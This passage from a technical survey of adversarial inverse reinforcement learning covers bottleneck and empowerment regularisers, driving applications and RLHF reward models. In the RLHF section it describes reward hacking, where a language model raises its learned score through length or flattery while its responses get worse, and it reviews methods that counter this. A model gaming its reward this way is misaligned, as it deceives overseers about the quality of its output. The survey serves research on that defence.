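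Removing the task variable and its mutual-information term lowered the kitchen score to 83.97. That variant had no information about which sequence to perform, so the drop shows that the policy needs the task variable, but it doesn't show how much the mutual-information term adds. During testing, the policies received the value of C directly, so the comparison measures how well they carry out a known task, not how well they infer it from a demonstration.

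To test transfer, Chen and colleagues used the options learned in one maze as a starting point in two others. The agent received the true reward for reaching each goal and learned faster than agents that started without the options. MH-AIRL can thus reuse movement skills, but this experiment doesn't involve the learned reward.

### Later approaches

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables*, first published in 2024, adapts PEMIRL to large populations such as taxi drivers, whose preferences differ in ways the data don't record. The reward becomes f(s,a,μ,m), where μ is the proportion of agents in each state, so a driver's reward for entering a district can depend on how many others are there. The mutual-information term is the same as PEMIRL's, but it now needs an estimate of μ for each type of driver, which the algorithm gets by inferring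 m for every demonstration and then calculating where drivers with each value of m tend to be. The paper reports higher average profits for drivers from applying the method to real data on passenger demand. Like PEMIRL, the method assumes the rules governing movement don't depend on m.

Liu and Zhang's algorithm, MPG, has no context variable. Its discriminator d(τ,(s,a)) takes a whole demonstration and one state-action pair, and estimates whether the pair comes from an expert on the demonstrated task. The training data include expert pairs from other tasks as negative examples. If the discriminator ignored the demonstration, it would classify pairs from an expert's trip to the kitchen as correct even when the demonstration showed a trip to the bedroom, and the training loss would penalise this error. The mismatched examples therefore serve the same purpose as PEMIRL's mutual-information term,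 but they require demonstrations grouped by task.

This discriminator gives little guidance in states that no expert visited. MPG therefore adds a second network, p(s), that estimates how many steps the agent is from the nearest expert state. It is zero at expert states and can fall by at most a fixed amount ζ per step. The full reward is

d(τ,(s,a)) + λ[p(s) − p(s′)]

where λ sets the weight of the guidance. The second part is a shaping term with Φ = −λp and a discount factor of 1. On navigation and manipulation tasks, MPG succeeded in 81.2% of trials on average, 24.7 percentage points more than the best of nine other methods on each task. Object positions and the robot's starting pose varied, so the policy had to do more than repeat the demonstrated path. However, the reward and the policy learned together in the target environment. To find out whether the reward would survive a moved wall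 or a damaged arm, one would have to freeze it and train a new policy after the change, as Yu and colleagues did.

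## Limiting the information that reaches the discriminator

PEMIRL's mutual-information term increases how much behaviour reveals about the task. *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018) uses mutual information for the opposite purpose, to limit how much information the discriminator can extract from each state. This makes the discriminator less accurate, which can help the policy. A discriminator that perfectly separates the expert from the policy may give all the policy's attempts the same score, even if some are much better than others.

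### When the discriminator is too accurate

Suppose an expert runs at 5 metres per second, while the policy manages speeds of 1 or 2. Let GAIL's discriminator be

D = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(v − 4)))

where v is the speed and k sets how sharply D changes around 4 metres per second. With k = 20, D is almost exactly 0 at both of the policy's speeds. The reward, −log(1 − D), is then also 0 at both, so training doesn't favour the faster run. With k = 1, D is 0.05 at speed 1 and 0.12 at speed 2. The rewards are 0.05 and 0.13, and the policy learns to speed up, although the discriminator is now less certain about every example.

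GANs for images have the same problem. Martin Arjovsky and Léon Bottou showed in 2017 that if the real and generated data don't overlap, a perfect discriminator exists and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The generator learns from that gradient, so it stops improving. Reinforcement learning doesn't need the gradient because it compares the rewards of actions the policy has tried, but it can't improve the policy if those rewards are all the same.

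The argument applies less directly to AIRL. Its policy receives log D − log(1 − D), which equals k(v − 4) in this example. With k = 20 the rewards are −60 and −40, so the sharper discriminator gives a stronger signal. Overfitting is probably the greater danger for AIRL. A flexible discriminator can use any detail that separates the demonstrations from the policy's behaviour, such as the exact line the expert took along a corridor. The learned reward may then be high on that line and low a few centimetres to either side. This does little harm in the training maze, but in another maze the same line may run into a wall.

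### The cap and its multiplier

Peng and colleagues split the discriminator into two parts. An encoder E(z|x) turns each input x into a random code z, drawn from a normal distribution whose mean and variance depend on x. A classifier then receives only z. The more the codes for different inputs overlap, the less information the classifier gets about x.

The mutual information between inputs and codes measures this:

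I(X;Z) = average over x of KL(E(z|x) ‖ p(z))

where p(z) is the distribution of codes over all inputs together. This distribution is hard to compute, so the method replaces it with a fixed one, r(z), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. The replacement gives

average of KL(E(z|x) ‖ r(z)) = I(X;Z) + KL(p(z) ‖ r(z)).

The last term can't be negative, so the left-hand side is an upper bound on the mutual information. If training keeps this average at or below a cap I_c, the mutual information can't exceed I_c either.

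To enforce the cap, the encoder and classifier minimise

(classification loss) + β · (average KL − I_c)

and after each step the algorithm updates the multiplier β:

β ← max(0, β + α · (average KL − I_c)).

If the codes carry more information than the cap allows, β rises and penalizes information more heavily. If they stay below the cap, β falls, possibly to zero, and the discriminator trains as usual. The cap applies to the average over equal numbers of expert and policy samples. Peng and colleagues compute the policy's reward from the mean of the code instead of a random draw, which they found sufficient.

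They also tried fixed values of β on an imitation task. With a very small β, the method performed like GAIL. A large β made early learning faster but led to a worse final policy. The adaptive version did best, presumably because the best value of β changes as the policy gets closer to the expert.

### What half a nat allows

A case with one-dimensional codes shows what the cap does to accuracy. Suppose the encoder gives every expert state a code centred at μ and every policy state a code centred at −μ, both with standard deviation σ. The KL cost of each code is

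½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

and the best classifier guesses "expert" whenever z is positive.

| Centres of the codes | σ | KL cost in nats | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1 | 1 | 0.50 | 84% |
| +1 and −1 | 0.1 | 2.31 | almost 100% |
| +0.71 and −0.71 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 84% |
| +0.80 and −0.80 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 90% |

Reducing the noise from 1 to 0.1 makes classification almost perfect but more than quadruples the KL divergence. The third row has the same ratio of μ to σ as the first, so it gives the same accuracy with a lower KL divergence. The last row is the most accurate code of this kind that a cap of 0.5 allows. When Peng and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to dance with this cap, the discriminator's accuracy settled at about 80%, whereas GAIL's discriminator quickly became almost perfect on the same task.

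Peng and colleagues write that telling two classes apart takes at least 1 bit, and that any cap below 1 therefore rules out perfect classification. But their KL formula uses natural logarithms, which measure information in nats, and 1 bit is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The guarantee therefore holds only for caps below 0.69. In the one-dimensional example, a cap just under 1 nat would still allow about 99% accuracy. None of their reported experiments used a cap above 0.5, so the slip doesn't affect the results.

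Adding noise doesn't have the same effect as a cap. If the noise goes into a hidden layer and nothing limits the size of the codes, the network can move the centres to +100 and −100, where noise with a standard deviation of 1 makes no practical difference. The KL term would impose a penalty of 5,000 nats for this.

Peng and colleagues also prove that a small enough cap keeps the generator's gradient from vanishing, because it makes expert and policy codes overlap. In one dimension, for example, limiting every code to 0.5 nats keeps its centre within 1 of zero, so expert and policy centres are at most 2 apart. The proof assumes that the cap holds for every input, but the algorithm enforces it only on average, so a few unusual states could still get codes that are easy to separate. The proof also covers only the gradient that a GAN's generator uses, not whether a learned reward works in another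 environment.

### A simpler rival: the gradient penalty

Researchers already had a cheaper way to smooth a discriminator. A gradient penalty adds the term

w · (average of ½‖∇ₓD‖² over expert samples)

to the discriminator's loss, where ∇ₓD is the rate at which the output changes with the input and w sets the strength of the penalty. It discourages steep changes around the demonstrations, such as a reward that drops sharply on either side of the expert's path. The bottleneck instead limits the total information in the codes, and training decides which information is worth keeping. Peng and colleagues regard the two as complementary, because the penalty guards against very large gradients and the bottleneck against vanishing ones.

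They first tested both on imitation. A humanoid with 34 degrees of freedom had to copy five movements, each from a single motion-capture clip. GAIL with the bottleneck is called VAIL (variational adversarial imitation learning). Averaged over the five movements, the error in joint angles was 0.83 radians for GAIL, 0.57 for GAIL with a gradient penalty, 0.33 for VAIL and 0.27 for VAIL with the penalty. Policies trained on a hand-designed reward reached 0.20. Most of the improvement came on acrobatic movements such as the spin kick. The errors on running were closer, at 0.17 for GAIL and 0.13 for VAIL. In a separate comparison, only VAIL learned to run from rendered video, while GAIL and a reward based on pixel differences both failed.

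These results, from three training runs per method, are good evidence that the bottleneck helps a policy imitate difficult movements. However, the body and the movement stayed the same throughout, and nobody trained a new policy on the finished discriminator.

### VAIRL

To learn a reusable reward, Peng and colleagues put the bottleneck into AIRL and call the result VAIRL (variational adversarial inverse reinforcement learning). The reward and the shaping term each get their own encoder, E_g and E_h, and AIRL's function f becomes

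f = g(z_g) + γh(z_h′) − h(z_h)

where z_g and z_h are codes for the current state and z_h′ is a code for the next one. The rest of the discriminator is the same as in AIRL.

The action probability π(a|s) therefore still enters the discriminator without passing through an encoder. The cap limits only the information that g and h can use, so the accuracies in the table above don't carry over exactly.

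The three codes also share one cap, since the KL divergence of independent codes is the sum of their separate divergences. A fact about a state uses roughly twice as much of the cap in h as in g, because h has to encode both the current and the next state. This could work against AIRL's design, which relies on h to absorb whatever is specific to the training environment. If the cap restricts h too much, some of that information may end up in g. Separate caps would let an engineer control this.

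The conditions for recovering the true reward assume that f matches the expert's advantage function, which it may be unable to do when the cap is tight. VAIRL therefore relies on a different argument from AIRL's, that a simple, smooth reward is more likely to be right in places the expert never visited. This is plausible when the true reward is smooth, like the distance to a target, but less so when it changes abruptly, as at the edge of a cliff.

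### The mirrored mazes

The main test of VAIRL uses two mazes in which an agent starts at the bottom and has to reach a target at the top. The C-maze, from the original AIRL experiments, has one internal wall, and the larger S-maze has two. Peng and colleagues learned a reward in each maze, flipped the maze from left to right, and trained a new policy there on the learned reward. The agent observed its position but not its velocity. Each method used 535 demonstrations from the last five stages of the expert's training.

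The table gives mean total reward and standard deviation over five runs. "VAIRL without the cap" keeps the random encoders but sets β to 0.

| Method | C-maze | S-maze |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL | −15.3 ± 7.8 | −0.2 ± 0.1 |
| AIRL with gradient penalty | −9.14 ± 0.4 | −0.14 ± 0.3 |
| VAIRL without the cap | −25.5 ± 7.2 | 62.3 ± 33.2 |
| VAIRL | −10.0 ± 2.2 | 74.0 ± 38.7 |
| VAIRL with gradient penalty | −9.18 ± 0.4 | 156.5 ± 5.6 |
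| Expert | −5.1 | 153.2 |

The scores are not comparable between mazes. In the C-maze, the true reward is the negative of the distance to the target, minus a small penalty for large actions, so the total can never be positive. The S-maze must use a different reward or add a constant.

On the C-maze, VAIRL does better than AIRL, and removing the cap lowers VAIRL's score to −25.5. But AIRL with a gradient penalty does at least as well as VAIRL and varies less between runs, and adding the bottleneck to the penalty doesn't change the result. An engineer with a problem like the C-maze could use the penalty alone, without the encoders or the multiplier.

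AIRL's low score on the C-maze may also be partly due to the implementation. Qureshi and colleagues ran state-only AIRL on a similar maze with a moved wall and got −8.07, where the expert scored −4.98. VAIRL scored worse, at −10.0, against an expert score that was almost the same. The set-ups differ in detail, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the bottleneck may add little to a well-tuned AIRL in a maze this simple.

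The S-maze results are harder to interpret. AIRL fails there with or without the gradient penalty, so the penalty isn't enough on its own. VAIRL scores 74.0 with the cap and 62.3 without it, a small difference compared with the standard deviations of 33.2 and 38.7. Most of the improvement over AIRL appears even when nothing limits the information, and may come from the noise or from the encoders' extra layer. Peng and colleagues argue from the drop in both mazes that noise can't explain the whole benefit, but only the C-maze results support this.

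VAIRL with the gradient penalty is the only method that matches the expert in the S-maze, and its advantage over VAIRL alone is far too large to be chance. The experiments don't include a run with the penalty and the encoders but no cap. If that also scored about 150, the cap would be unnecessary in the S-maze. Peng and colleagues used a cap of 0.5 nats and a penalty weight of 0.1 in the C-maze, but 0.05 nats and 0.01 in the S-maze. A new problem would probably need its own tuning, which is difficult if the test environment isn't available in advance.

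The bottleneck doesn't replace AIRL's separate reward function. VAIL, which has the bottleneck but no such function, scored −65.6 in the flipped C-maze, worse than GAIL's −24.6.

Both maze experiments change the dynamics but keep the goal the same. If the goal changed too, a very tight cap on information could hurt, because the discarded details might matter for the new goal.

### Empowerment: increasing information instead

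Qureshi and colleagues also use mutual information to make AIRL's reward more reusable, but they increase it, and they measure it between actions and their outcomes. The empowerment of a state s is

Φ(s) = max I(a; s′ | s)

where the maximum is over all ways of choosing the action a. It measures how much control the agent has over what happens next. In an open area where four moves lead to four different cells, empowerment is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. In a dead end where three of the four moves leave the agent in place, there are only two outcomes and it is ln 2, or 0.69.

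Their algorithm, EAIRL (empowerment-regularised AIRL), uses empowerment in two places. It replaces AIRL's free shaping function h, so that

f = r(s,a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

and it also gives the policy a bonus for reaching states with high empowerment. To estimate Φ, the algorithm trains another network to guess which action led from one state to the next. The guess is easy when different actions have different results. The reward r may depend on the action, unlike the state-only version of AIRL.

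Qureshi and colleagues tested the learned rewards on the moved wall and the disabled ant by training new policies, with five runs each.

| Method | Inputs to the reward | Shifted maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | state and action | −19.28 ± 2.03 | 46.12 ± 14.37 |
| AIRL | state only | −8.07 ± 0.50 | 175.51 ± 27.31 |
| EAIRL | state and action | −7.01 ± 0.61 | 348.43 ± 43.17 |
| Expert | true reward | −4.98 ± 0.29 | 432.66 ± 14.38 |

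On the ant, EAIRL reaches 81% of the expert's score, compared with 41% for state-only AIRL. The torque penalty, which the state-only version doesn't capture, may explain part of the gap. In plain imitation, EAIRL performs about as well as AIRL with a state-action reward.

The result is surprising, because an action-dependent reward can hide a shaping term that fails when the dynamics change. Fixing the shaping function to Φ doesn't remove this risk. If f reaches the expert's advantage under deterministic dynamics, the learned reward is

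(true reward) + γU(s′) − U(s), with U = V* − Φ

where V* is the optimal value function. The extra part disappears only if value and empowerment differ by a constant. In a maze they don't, since value rises towards the target while empowerment is much the same across the open floor. AIRL's theorems therefore can't explain why EAIRL transfers well.

Qureshi and colleagues also suggest that an ordinary policy quickly settles on behaviour close to the demonstrations, so the discriminator sees few other states. A policy that also seeks control over its surroundings visits more of them, which should give a better reward away from the expert's path. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it on its own, because EAIRL differs from the state-action version of AIRL in both the shaping term and the policy's training. Keeping AIRL's free shaping term h and adding only the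 control bonus to the policy would separate the effects of these two changes.

EAIRL and VAIRL could be combined, since EAIRL changes which states the policy visits and VAIRL limits the information the discriminator can use. So far, both have shown benefits only when the goal stays the same.

### Bottlenecks in reward models trained on preferences

Researchers have applied the same idea to language models, where the data are comparisons instead of demonstrations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two responses to a prompt and choose the better one. A reward model learns to give the chosen response a higher score, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well. As training continues, the score often keeps rising while the responses get worse, which is called reward hacking. This can happen, for example, because the reward model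 gives higher scores to long answers.

In RLHF, the reward model is usually frozen while the policy trains, so the two do not have to be kept in balance. The argument about vanishing gradients therefore does not apply, which leaves only the argument about overfitting. Every RLHF experiment also tests re-optimisation, which many of the imitation experiments above do not.

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, put a bottleneck between the reward model's language network and its final score. With X as the pair of responses, S as their codes and Y as the human choice, the objective is to maximise

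I(S;Y) − β · I(X;S|Y).

The first term rewards codes that predict the choice, and the second penalises any other information about the responses. In practice, the penalty is the same KL term as in the discriminator bottleneck, with a fixed weight β instead of a cap. This term bounds all the information in the codes, so it penalises useful information too.

To measure reward hacking, Miao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of a human judge. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, with 25% of the labels deliberately reversed in one version. When they optimised a language model against an ordinary reward model, the judge's score eventually fell while the learned score kept rising. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising. When they trained the policy on prompts from a different dataset, with the judge's preferences unchanged, InfoRM's results held up but the ordinary model's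 deteriorated badly.

A later experiment used real human comparisons, and GPT-4 judged the resulting language models. On prompts asking for help, InfoRM beat an ordinary reward model in 54.5% of GPT-4's judgments and lost in 12.0%. Against an ordinary reward model with a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point, it won 49.0% and lost 19.5%. On prompts from another dataset, the margin was smaller, at 38.5% to 26.3%.

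This penalty on the policy is a simple alternative to the bottleneck, like the gradient penalty in the mazes. A later study makes the comparison less favourable. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, tested InfoRM on four language models. On requests for help, it won 62% to 71% of comparisons with the penalised baseline. The table shows the results for three of the models on prompts that test whether responses are harmless. IBL is an additional penalty, explained below.

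| Language model | InfoRM wins | InfoRM loses | InfoRM with IBL wins | InfoRM with IBL loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 34.9% | 28.4% | 42.8% | 16.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.6% | 32.9% | 45.2% | 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.7% | 37.8% | 33.9% | 27.1% |

The bottleneck alone has a small advantage on two models and loses on Qwen2.5-7B. On the fourth model, Llama3-8B, it wins 25.1% of comparisons and loses 27.3%. A better reward model therefore doesn't remove the need to restrain the policy.

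IBL restrains the policy by reducing the reward in proportion to how far a response's code is from those of the language model's original responses. Miao and colleagues found that responses GPT-4 had labelled as reward hacking tended to have unusual codes, far from the original ones, and they checked this pattern on 15 datasets. The share of unusual codes can also serve as a warning during training. But GPT-4 supplied both the hacking labels and the final verdicts, so the study depends heavily on one judge. The penalty could also discourage a response that is unusual because it is better than anything the original model wrote.

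A bottleneck also can't distinguish a cause of human approval from something that merely accompanies it. Suppose the longer response wins 70% of the comparisons in the training data. Knowing which response is longer then provides 0.08 nats of information about the choice and 0.61 nats of other information. On its own, InfoRM's objective keeps this feature whenever β is below about 0.13, even if length has nothing to do with quality. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that compression can't guarantee the removal of any particular bias.

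Li and colleagues' method, DIR, minimises the mutual information between a bias specified in advance and the reward model's prediction. They tested it on length, formatting and flattery of the user, and report better results than earlier methods, both on reward model benchmarks and in the abilities of language models trained with those reward models. DIR can only remove biases that its users have thought of. It may also remove too much, since longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more information.

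Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid naming the biases. Their method, CausalRM, splits the code into two parts. One passes through a bottleneck and determines the reward. The other is meant to hold irrelevant features such as length, and the network's original representation must be recoverable from the two together. A second classifier learns to predict the human choice from the supposedly irrelevant part, and training changes that part to make the classifier fail.

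This last step has a weakness when a bias is common in the data. If length predicts the human choice, the second classifier can use it, so training tends to remove length from the irrelevant part. The reconstruction requirement then favours keeping length in the part that determines the reward, and only the bottleneck on that part counteracts this. Yang and colleagues nevertheless report that CausalRM's rewards depend less on length and flattery, and that it improves on earlier reward models in mathematics and dialogue, including on datasets not used in training. The method may therefore work better than its design suggests, though the result depends on the balance between several penalties.

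These experiments test whether a reward still works when a policy is trained to maximise it and when the prompts are unfamiliar. They have no counterpart to the moved wall or the damaged leg, because a language model's actions always have the same effect, which is to add a piece of text to the response.

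## Adding hand-written semantic terms to the reward

In most of the methods described so far, the reward comes almost entirely from data. But engineers often know part of it in advance. A car should not hit other cars, for example, and demonstrations are a poor way to teach this because careful drivers provide no examples of crashes. An engineer can instead write a semantic term, a piece of reward with a plain meaning such as −30 for a collision, and let AIRL learn the rest. (Language models can write such terms too, as a later section explains.)

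Driving researchers have used this idea repeatedly. Several of the driving models below needed partly hand-crafted rewards to work well, although the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) presents AIRL as a way to get realistic traffic without hand-crafted rewards.

### Four terms for a lane change

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Human-like Decision Making for Autonomous Driving via Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied AIRL to a simulated car told to change lanes. As in the Meta-AIRL experiments, the policy picks a gap in the other lane and decides whether to move into it. Here there are four gaps to choose from, but the car can move sideways only towards the adjacent one, so it must first speed up or slow down to use another. A conventional controller turns these decisions into steering and acceleration,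 and the car can abandon a lane change that becomes dangerous.

Their method, augmented AIRL, adds four semantic terms:

- +15 for completing the lane change
- −30 for a collision
- −1 for entering another vehicle's safety margin
- +0.3 for moving sideways, which encourages the car to start promptly

Wang and colleagues chose these values so that the terms would have similar totals over an episode, with a larger punishment for collisions. Each term also has a weight that the algorithm learns along with the rest of the discriminator. If w·r_sem is the weighted sum of the four terms, the method replaces AIRL's f with

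F(s,a) = f(s,a) + w·r_sem(s,a)

and leaves the rest of the discriminator unchanged, so the policy's reward is F − log π. In the network, the four values enter at the last layer, so each contributes to F in direct proportion to its weight. A revised version of the paper appeared at a robotics conference as *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving via Augmented Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

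### Changing the policy's reward or the discriminator

A simpler option is to leave the discriminator alone and add the terms only to the policy's reward. This changes the behaviour that training aims for. Suppose that there is a single decision, and the expert takes a risky action 10% of the time. AIRL's f converges to log π_E, so a policy that also receives a semantic term r ends up with

π(a) proportional to π_E(a) · exp(r(a)).

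A penalty of 1 on the risky action lowers its probability from 10% to about 4%. With a penalty of 30, the policy practically never takes it, so the policy is safer than the expert but no longer imitates the expert exactly. If the expert never takes the risky action, π_E is already zero for that action and the penalty doesn't change the final policy, though it may speed up training.

In *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior*, Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2019) prove a related result for their method, reward augmented imitation learning (RAIL), which adds penalties to a GAIL-style objective. Under idealised conditions, the policy converges to the one that most closely matches the expert among policies that never do anything forbidden. The proof treats the penalties as absolute prohibitions, but the algorithm uses finite penalties.

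In Bhattacharyya and colleagues' experiments, one shared policy controlled 100 cars on a simulated stretch of Californian highway. Each car lost R points for a collision or for leaving the road, and R/2 for braking harder than 3 m/s². In a smoother version, the penalty increased gradually as a car approached the edge of the road or braked harder. After trying values of R up to 5,000, they chose 2,000 for the first version and 1,000 for the smoother one.

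Collisions, off-road driving and hard braking were all less common than in the same model without penalties, which is unsurprising because the penalties target these events. The number of lane changes and the time gaps between cars also moved closer to the human data, which is more impressive because no penalty targeted them. The test recordings came from the same stretch of highway as the training data, so they don't show how the policy would drive elsewhere.

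A later account of this work, *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020), gives a reason to be careful with collision counts. In earlier tests with a single controlled car, a rule-based driver designed not to crash had about as many collisions as a GAIL policy, possibly because the recorded vehicles around it couldn't fully react.

A penalty can also produce unintended behaviour. In *Human-Like Autonomous Driving on Dense Traffic*, Yildirim and Fallah (2023) added a collision penalty to the policy update in GAIL and tested it on recordings of German highways. The average number of collisions fell from 34.67 to 30.35, but average speed also fell, from 122.9 to 90.8 km/h, below the human average of 104.3. The car had learned to coast while the road was fairly empty, which delayed its arrival in heavier traffic. Behavioural cloning did much better,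 with 10.57 collisions in its best version. Some collisions were unavoidable because the other vehicles in this simulator couldn't react to the car.

Wang and colleagues also tried adding their semantic terms only to the policy's reward. They say this helped marginally, but their results table has no row for it. They suggest that the policy and the discriminator become mismatched when only one receives them.

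If the terms are put inside the discriminator instead, they can help it learn, but they can't make the final policy safer than the expert. At the optimum, F equals log π_E and the policy equals the expert's, just as in ordinary AIRL. Early in training, the policy crashes often and the expert doesn't, so adjusting the single weight on the collision term lowers the reward for every crash at once. Without that term, the network has to learn to recognize crashes from the vehicles' positions and speeds.

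### What the trained weights mean

It is tempting to read the trained weights as the expert's priorities. If the collision weight ended up twice as large as before, perhaps the expert cares twice as much about collisions. But training determines only the sum F, and the flexible part f can compensate for any change in the weights. If we replace w with w′ and f with

f′ = f + (w − w′)·r_sem

then F stays the same for every state and action. The discriminator's output is therefore the same too, as is the reward that the policy receives. The only requirement is that f can represent the semantic terms. It can do so exactly for any term that depends only on the state and action in its input, if the network is flexible enough.

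The table shows three weights for the collision term that give the same discriminator. In each case F is −6 at a crash, so D would be about 0.005 if the policy gave the action a probability of 0.5. The last column shows what could happen if the network failed to recognise an unfamiliar kind of crash, so that f was 0.

| Collision weight | Weighted collision term | f at a familiar crash | F at a familiar crash | F at an unrecognised crash |
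|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −6 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| 0 | 0 | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| −0.1 | +3 | −9 | −6 | +3 |

We can't tell from the demonstrations which row is right, even though the weight in the last row suggests that the expert likes crashing. The choice makes no difference on familiar roads, but it could matter a lot on a new road, because the simulator still detects every collision correctly while f has to generalise from its training data. The reward would still punish a crash there with the first row's weight, but would encourage one with the last row's.

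Ordinary training probably won't produce a negative collision weight, because only the policy's data contain crashes and the discriminator learns to associate them with the policy. But if the expert never crashes, the discriminator's loss keeps falling as F at a crash goes towards minus infinity. The size of the collision weight then depends partly on how often the policy crashed during training and how long training lasted, neither of which reflects the expert's priorities.

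The hand-picked values also matter, even though the weights are trainable. In plain gradient descent, a step changes a term's weight in proportion to the term's value, so the term's contribution to F changes in proportion to the value squared. For the same error, one update therefore changes the contribution of the collision term (−30) 10,000 times as much as that of the sideways-movement term (0.3). A penalty on large weights would single out one solution, but it would favour terms with large preset values, since even a small weight on −30 has a large effect.

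This ambiguity is part of a wider problem with AIRL. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) points out that adversarial training alone doesn't guarantee that the learned f matches the true reward, and adds a supervised loss to the discriminator's objective. Semantic terms don't provide that guarantee, because the discriminator still only has to fit the demonstrated behaviour.

### The lane-change results

Wang and colleagues tested augmented AIRL in a simulator where other vehicles interact with the learning car. The expert demonstrations came from a rule-based program, so "human-like" in the paper's title means similar to that program. They compared the method with AIRL, GAIL and two reinforcement-learning baselines, TRPO alone and TRPO starting from a behaviourally cloned policy.

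The table shows averages for the final policies after 15,000 training iterations. Decision steps measure how long the car takes to decide, and changing steps measure how long it takes to change lanes. The aim is to match the expert on both.

| Method | Total reward | Success rate | Decision steps | Changing steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 14.89 | 0.46 | 129.78 | 54.86 |
| Cloning, then TRPO | 15.11 | 0.41 | 122.38 | 56.29 |
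| GAIL | 15.67 | 0.955 | 77.44 | 55.57 |
| AIRL | 17.58 | 0.99 | 67.54 | 52.53 |
| Augmented AIRL | 22.12 | 1.00 | 65.58 | 58.28 |
| Expert | 24.21 | 1.00 | 67.74 | 58.18 |

Augmented AIRL closes about two thirds of the gap in total reward between AIRL and the expert, and it almost exactly matches the expert's time for changing lanes. The success rate had little room to improve. The paper claims the best result on every metric in one place and on "almost all" in another. The second claim is accurate, because AIRL's decision time differs from the expert's by 0.20 steps and augmented AIRL's by 2.16. Both differences are small relative to the standard deviations of 8.41 steps for AIRL and 5.66 for augmented AIRL, so neither method has a clear advantage in decision time.

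Total reward is not a fully neutral measure for comparing these methods. Nobody knows the true reward for driving, so Wang and colleagues scored every method with the reward function they had written for the reinforcement-learning baselines. It covers safety, efficiency and comfort, which overlap with the semantic terms. Augmented AIRL was therefore trained with some information about what the score would measure, while AIRL and GAIL had no direct signal for success or collisions. A fairer comparison would give AIRL the same four events as ordinary inputs to its network, without the preset values or the direct connection to F. If AIRL then matched augmented AIRL, the benefit would come from the extra information and not from the way augmented AIRL uses it.

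But extra information alone doesn't guarantee good driving. The two TRPO baselines trained directly on the reward function used for scoring, but still scored lower than GAIL, which trained without it. They probably failed to find good behaviour by trial and error, a problem that demonstrations help solve.

The discriminator's loss offers some support for Wang and colleagues' explanation. AIRL's final loss was 0.694, about what a discriminator gets by guessing (ln 2, or 0.693). AIRL's policy still scored well below the expert, so the discriminator was missing differences that affected the score. Augmented AIRL's loss was 0.625, which suggests its discriminator could still detect some differences and give the policy something to improve. The lower loss also means training had not reached the optimum, where F equals log π_E, so the trained weights are even harder to interpret.

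In separate tests, Wang and colleagues ran 50 episodes at each of five points during training, and augmented AIRL again did best overall. But the reported standard deviations are for the final saved models, so they don't show how much the advantage would vary across training runs with different random initial weights.

### Other roads and other goals

Wang and colleagues suggest that the learned reward could be useful in different environments, but they never train a new policy on it. AIRL's transfer theorem doesn't support this either, because augmented AIRL learns a single function f(s,a) instead of a state-only reward with a separate shaping term. The learned reward could therefore favour moves that worked only in the original traffic. When Wang and colleagues later tested Meta-AIRL on an unfamiliar driving style, they left out the semantic terms.

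*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) discusses whether a reward learned from one car in one city could train another car in another city, but its experiments use a gridworld. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains new policies on learned rewards in changed environments, but only in point mazes and with simulated ants.

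The closest driving experiments use a much simpler hand-written term, a bonus for staying on the road. In *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving*, Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025) found that cars trained with AIRL drove off the road immediately. The discriminator usually classified the policy's behaviour correctly, so the reward was negative on average, and leaving the road ended the episode. For example, with a reward of −2 per step and their discount factor of 0.95, driving on indefinitely is worth −2/(1 − 0.95) = −40, so ending the episode at once is better. Adding a bonus of 5 per step makes driving on worth +60.

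With this constant, 0.65% of the AIRL-trained cars collided within 10 seconds, compared with 10.61% for behavioural cloning. The constant stopped cars from leaving the road because leaving it ended the task early. Konstantinidis and colleagues write that the constant doesn't change the optimal behaviour with respect to the discriminator, but that holds only if an agent can't end the task early.

The right constant depends on the discriminator's accuracy, because a more accurate discriminator gives lower rewards. Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, therefore adjust the constant during training to keep the average reward at a chosen target. Higher targets made driving safer, but beyond a certain point the cars' positions became less realistic. The best target was 9 on one dataset and 33 on another,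 so the target still needs tuning.

They also trained models on one dataset, recorded mainly in Germany, and tested them on another with roads in Germany, China and the USA. The table gives means over seven training runs, with standard deviations for collisions. GraphAIRL is the group's earlier AIRL model. The newer model describes each vehicle and piece of road in its own coordinate frame. The position error is the distance from the real driver's position after 10 seconds.

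| Model | Bonus per step | Collisions | Off-road | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | none | 19.69% ± 1.46 | 13.95% | 15.62 m |
| GraphAIRL | fixed at 5 | 5.54% ± 2.57 | 4.12% | 16.05 m |
| GraphAIRL | adaptive | 3.24% ± 0.84 | 3.89% | 14.44 m |
| Newer AIRL model | adaptive | 0.51% ± 0.16 | 1.11% | 12.62 m |

The adaptive bonus appears to reduce collisions on unfamiliar roads, though results vary considerably between runs. Changing how the network represents the road helped more, reducing collisions from 3.24% to 0.51% with the same kind of bonus. These figures all come from policy transfer, so they are evidence that the bonus can produce a more robust policy, but they don't test the learned reward.

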